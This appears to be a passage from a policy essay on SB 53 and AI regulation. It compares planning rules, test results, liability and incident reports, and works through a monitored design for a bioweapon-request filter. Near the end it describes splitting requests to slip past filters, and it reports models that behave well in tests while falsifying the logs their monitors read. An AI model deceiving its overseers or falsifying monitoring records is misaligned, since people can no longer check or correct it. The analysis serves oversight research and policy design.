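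Test results are easier to get than counts of incidents and can sometimes stand in for a catastrophe that nobody can measure. Coglianese and Lazer accept a substitute measure if it is closely tied to the result, as when a regulator works out a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. A biological filter's failure rate is a decent substitute for the risk that a novice gets help from the model, but xAI's score for lying was a poor one for the risk of losing control of a model.

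Coglianese and Lazer also point out that a regulator can treat parts of one problem differently. SB 53 relies mostly on process for all catastrophic risk, so it goes without measurement even where measurement would work.

### Making firms look and making them act

A planning rule can require a firm to analyse its risks, to act on the analysis, or both. Coglianese and Lazer use the firm's incentives to determine which is necessary. A firm will voluntarily analyse a risk if it expects to gain more from the findings than the analysis costs, and it will act on them if doing so is profitable.

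In their example, a firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an analysis will reveal a way to save $1 million. The analysis is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will do it if it costs less than that. But suppose the analysis also has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a step that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The firm now expects to lose $100,000 even before it pays for the analysis, so it prefers not to do the analysis.

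Anthropic's old promise to pause gave the company a similar incentive not to find dangerous abilities. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess risks, but it doesn't specify how thorough an assessment must be. A rule that requires developers to act on dangerous findings therefore also needs to require them to look for dangerous abilities and report details an outsider can check, such as how many days the testing lasted and which attacks the testers tried.

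Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is a firm with too little reason either to analyse its risks or to act on them, and catastrophic AI risk is surely such a case. They add that a firm has little to gain from listing a hazard that inspectors would never spot, especially if it is expensive to fix. Planning rules rely on firms because they know their own risks best, but that knowledge also helps them hide those risks.

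### Rules before harm and liability after it

A legal system can also wait for harm and make whoever caused it pay. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), an economic analysis that appeared in a law journal the following year, identifies four things that decide whether liability or regulation works better:

- who knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for the harm
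- whether the victims would sue
- what each system costs to run

Liability works well when companies know their own risks better than officials do, because it lets them decide how careful to be. It can also be cheap, since courts examine a company's conduct only after something goes wrong. Regulation works better when a company could cause harm and avoid paying for it.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) makes this precise. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

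x + p(x)·h

Here x is what the company spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident would do. A company that worries only about lawsuits minimises

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is the value of everything the company owns. The company can't lose more than it owns, so harm beyond y has no effect on its decisions.

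Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and victims have a 50 per cent chance of winning a lawsuit. An accident that does $50 million of harm would cost the developer $25 million on average, or half the harm. A catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm would cost it $50 billion on average, or a twentieth of the harm. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $1 billion a year to society and $50 million a year to the developer. If the safeguard costs $200 million a year, the developer won't buy it.

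Even so, $50 million is fifty times the largest fine for a violation of SB 53, so liability could influence a rich developer more than the act's penalties do. The limit on what a company can pay also matters less for catastrophes at the lower end of SB 53's definition, since a company with $100 billion could pay for $1 billion of damage in full.

The chance of a successful lawsuit may be the bigger problem. If an attacker used two chatbots and a textbook, victims would struggle to prove which of them made the difference. Shavell treats the chance of a successful lawsuit as fixed, but reports can change it. Victims will have a much stronger case if the developer's own test report recorded the weakness that the attacker used. The developer's lawyers know this, so they may want the report to contain less.

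Shavell concludes that combining regulation with liability is generally best. When companies can be sued, a regulator can usually set a lower standard, because the companies that pose the largest risks will do more than the standard requires. If victims are unlikely to sue, or the harm far exceeds what the company owns, as in the worst AI catastrophes, liability adds nothing and the regulator must set the standard as if lawsuits didn't exist.

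Companies may also underestimate a risk, which weakens liability further. Shavell shows that a regulator with better information can correct for this. AI regulators rarely know more than the developers, but by comparing confidential reports from all of them, they could learn things that no single developer knows.

The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna has asked for "mandatory liability and criminal penalties" for companies whose AI does illegal things. The best argument for his position is that liability covers harms nobody thought to list in a framework, and a company can't reduce its liability by promising less. Criminal penalties would also partly solve the problem of companies that can't pay, since an executive can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt. But a prosecution after a pandemic comes too late for the victims, and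 an executive who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely won't worry much about prison.

### How much should the government decide?

Coglianese has long defended planning rules for AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), he and the computer scientist Colton Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. A ban on using race in algorithms, for instance, wouldn't stop a model from discriminating by postcode, and it could prevent developers from finding and fixing the bias. They would make companies manage their own risks continuously. Models that have caused trouble before would face stricter conditions, which might include more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or official approval of the company's plan. They accept fixed rules where the right answer is obvious.

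Coglianese and Crum also warn that companies may "go through the motions", so they want regular audits. Their argument is based partly on the variety of AI, from self-driving cars to hiring software, and that part is weaker for a law like SB 53, which covers three kinds of danger at a handful of companies.

The policy writer Dean Ball would keep SB 53 non-prescriptive. Dario Amodei used to hold a similar view. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 his company could foresee dangers such as biological weapons but not the exact form they would take. Detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real risks, so he supported disclosure first. A bad rule can also do lasting damage, because companies organise their work around it and legislatures are slow to repeal it. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but also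 for moving beyond it once the risks are clear, and Amodei now thinks they are.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thinks SB 53 lacks verification, minimum standards, emergency powers and a way to keep its rules current. If a company discovers a serious catastrophic risk in a model that the public is already using, the act doesn't require the company to address the risk unless its own framework does. ARI wants federal agencies to be able to set standards, possibly based on best practices that companies already follow. This partly answers the worry about premature rules, because officials would copy methods already in use.

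Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* makes a similar criticism. It rates the act on ten principles, giving it "partial" on security, transparency and cooperation, "vague" on five others including safety and accountability, and "absent" on data stewardship and explainability. Its conclusion that the act merely provides "disclosure of intentions" goes a little too far, since developers must also follow their frameworks and summarise their test results. Some of the principles, such as respect for intellectual property in training data, have little to do with catastrophes. The low rating for accountability is harder to dismiss, because the act requires no independent audit.

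#### Private regulators and the power to block

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a way for the government to set outcomes without doing all the technical work. The government would decide what results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them, and each AI company would have to hire one. These regulators could pay for scarce experts and change their methods quickly, and they would compete to find cheap ways of achieving the results.

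But the government still has to know whether a private regulator's clients are safe. It could check whether they met a target for filter failures but not one for catastrophes, and without that check companies would tend to choose whichever regulator demanded the least. The proposal therefore works best for risks that can be tested reliably.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's Frontier Act takes a related approach. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

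Amodei's plan of 30 November 2026 combines several of these approaches. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe its five rules.

| Proposed rule | What kind of tool it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before training a model or using it internally | Process | The company may not look hard |
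| Compulsory tests by the state or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model | Test result with a penalty attached | Someone must define unacceptable risk |
| Evaluators inside companies with access like employees' | A check on process | They see only what they think to ask for |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a stronger model helps to build the next | Prescribed step | Someone must decide which models count |
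| Limits on ability that rise only as safeguards improve | Test result with a penalty attached | Both ability and safeguards are hard to measure |

The plan's best feature is that it doesn't depend on any one kind of evidence. A regulator can verify a waiting period mostly by checking dates, even if every safety test turns out to be flawed. Companies would still be liable for harm even if they had followed the rules, which fits Shavell's case for combining regulation with liability. States could set stricter rules than the federal ones.

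Anthropic has started doing some of this voluntarily. InfoCom reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Anthropic's trial of a waiting period will last only 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90.

Amodei's June essay compares AI to aircraft, which regulators test before allowing them to fly. The comparison is a better argument for outside testing than for trusting the results, because aviation regulators have learned from decades of crashes and AI regulators have no catastrophes to study. Representative Greg Casar thinks the November plan is too weak and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei replies that stopping development is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology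 first. Reporting can't settle that dispute, but test results could show how close a model is to the level of power at which Casar would ban it.

### The three kinds of report side by side

Process reports, test results and reports of consequences have different weaknesses, so a company that wants to mislead a regulator must do something different for each.

| | Process report | Test result | Consequence report |
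|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | Whether the company looked for a risk and did what it promised | How well a safeguard or model did against the tests tried | What went wrong in real use |
| How a company can game it | Make vague promises, or take steps that achieve little | Use weak attacks, stop early, or publish the best of several scores | Look less hard, or define incidents narrowly |
| What checking it costs | Little for documents, much more for records and interviews | Skilled testers and access to the model, though a sample may be enough | Little if outsiders can see the event, a great deal if only the company can |
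| How soon it warns | Before release, but only about missing steps | Before release, often within days | After the event, though small incidents can warn of larger ones |

Test results give the best balance of early warning and real information when a good test exists. Process reports are the only early evidence when there is no good test, and they also show how tests came about. Consequence reports arrive last, but they can reveal problems that neither the company nor its testers had thought of.

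### A combined design for one risk

The Department of Agriculture already combines planning with testing in meat plants by adding its own limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to the firms' safety plans. According to Coglianese and Lazer, testing alone would not be enough, because it covers few samples and some meat has to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive.

A regulator could do the same for a biological filter and add a count of incidents. With illustrative numbers, it might work like this:

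- **Plan.** The developer's framework promises three weeks of attacks by outside biologists before each release. If more than 10 in 1,000 dangerous requests get through, the release must wait.
- **Test result.** A team that the developer didn't choose makes 2,000 attempts with tricks of its own. Eight get through, or 4 in 1,000. Allowing for chance, the true rate for those tricks is probably between 2 and 8 in 1,000. The team publishes this figure and the number of days it worked, and gives only the regulator the details of the tricks.
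- **Incidents.** After release, the company searches its records for dangerous requests that got through and reports the number every month. Outside testers also use ordinary accounts to send 100 requests that they know the filter misses, and report how many of them the company found.

The reports now overlap. Suppose the filter blocks 50,000 dangerous requests in a month and lets through 4 in every 1,000, so that about 200 reach the model. A company that finds 80 per cent of the testers' planted requests should then find about 160 of those 200. The number could be lower if ordinary users are clumsier than expert testers, but it shouldn't be much higher.

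| What the reports contain | What the regulator should suspect |
|---|---|
| 4 in 1,000 in the test, 120 incidents, 80 of 100 planted requests found | Nothing, since the reports agree |
| The same, but 900 incidents | Users know a trick that the testers missed, or the company weakened the filter after the test |
| The same test result, but 10 incidents and only 10 planted requests found | The company's monitoring is poor, so the low count means little |
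| The company reports three weeks of testing, but the testers record five days | The company broke its promise and misreported what it did |
| 30 in 1,000 in the test, and the company released the model | The company broke its own limit |

With 900 incidents, the real failure rate would be about 22 in 1,000, more than twice the limit, even though the test result was genuine. Under SB 53, the developer could report the testing and a good result, and would not have to publish anything later that exposed the problem.

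A regulator would need clear legal power to set the limit. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the Department of Agriculture had exceeded its authority by setting *Salmonella* limits that counted some contamination already in the meat when it reached the plant. A limit on filter failures avoids that objection because it measures something the developer controls.

#### What the design would still miss

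The limit may be too loose. A failure rate of 4 in 1,000 means about 200 dangerous answers a month, and one may be enough to cause harm if it reaches someone who would use it. A regulator could require a lower rate, but confirming it would take far more test attempts.

Some attackers would never trigger the filter because they could split a dangerous project into dozens of harmless-looking questions and spread them over several accounts or companies' models. Testers who judge one request at a time would miss this, and so would reviewers who search for dangerous requests.

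Other attackers could avoid the filter. Somebody who stole the model's weights could run the model without a filter, and the company would have no record of what they asked. A small developer below the legal threshold might also release a capable model with no filter.

Incident reports can also be too slow. Monthly reports would reveal a new trick after a few weeks, which helps if a hundred curious users find it first but not if the first person to find it already has a laboratory.

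The design also depends on the reports having independent weaknesses. A filter is a simple program, so a trick that gets past it won't necessarily fool the people who search the records later. But a model that hides its intentions could behave well in tests and also falsify the logs that its monitors read, as OpenAI's models did in July. The plan, the test result and the incident count could then be consistent and all be wrong.
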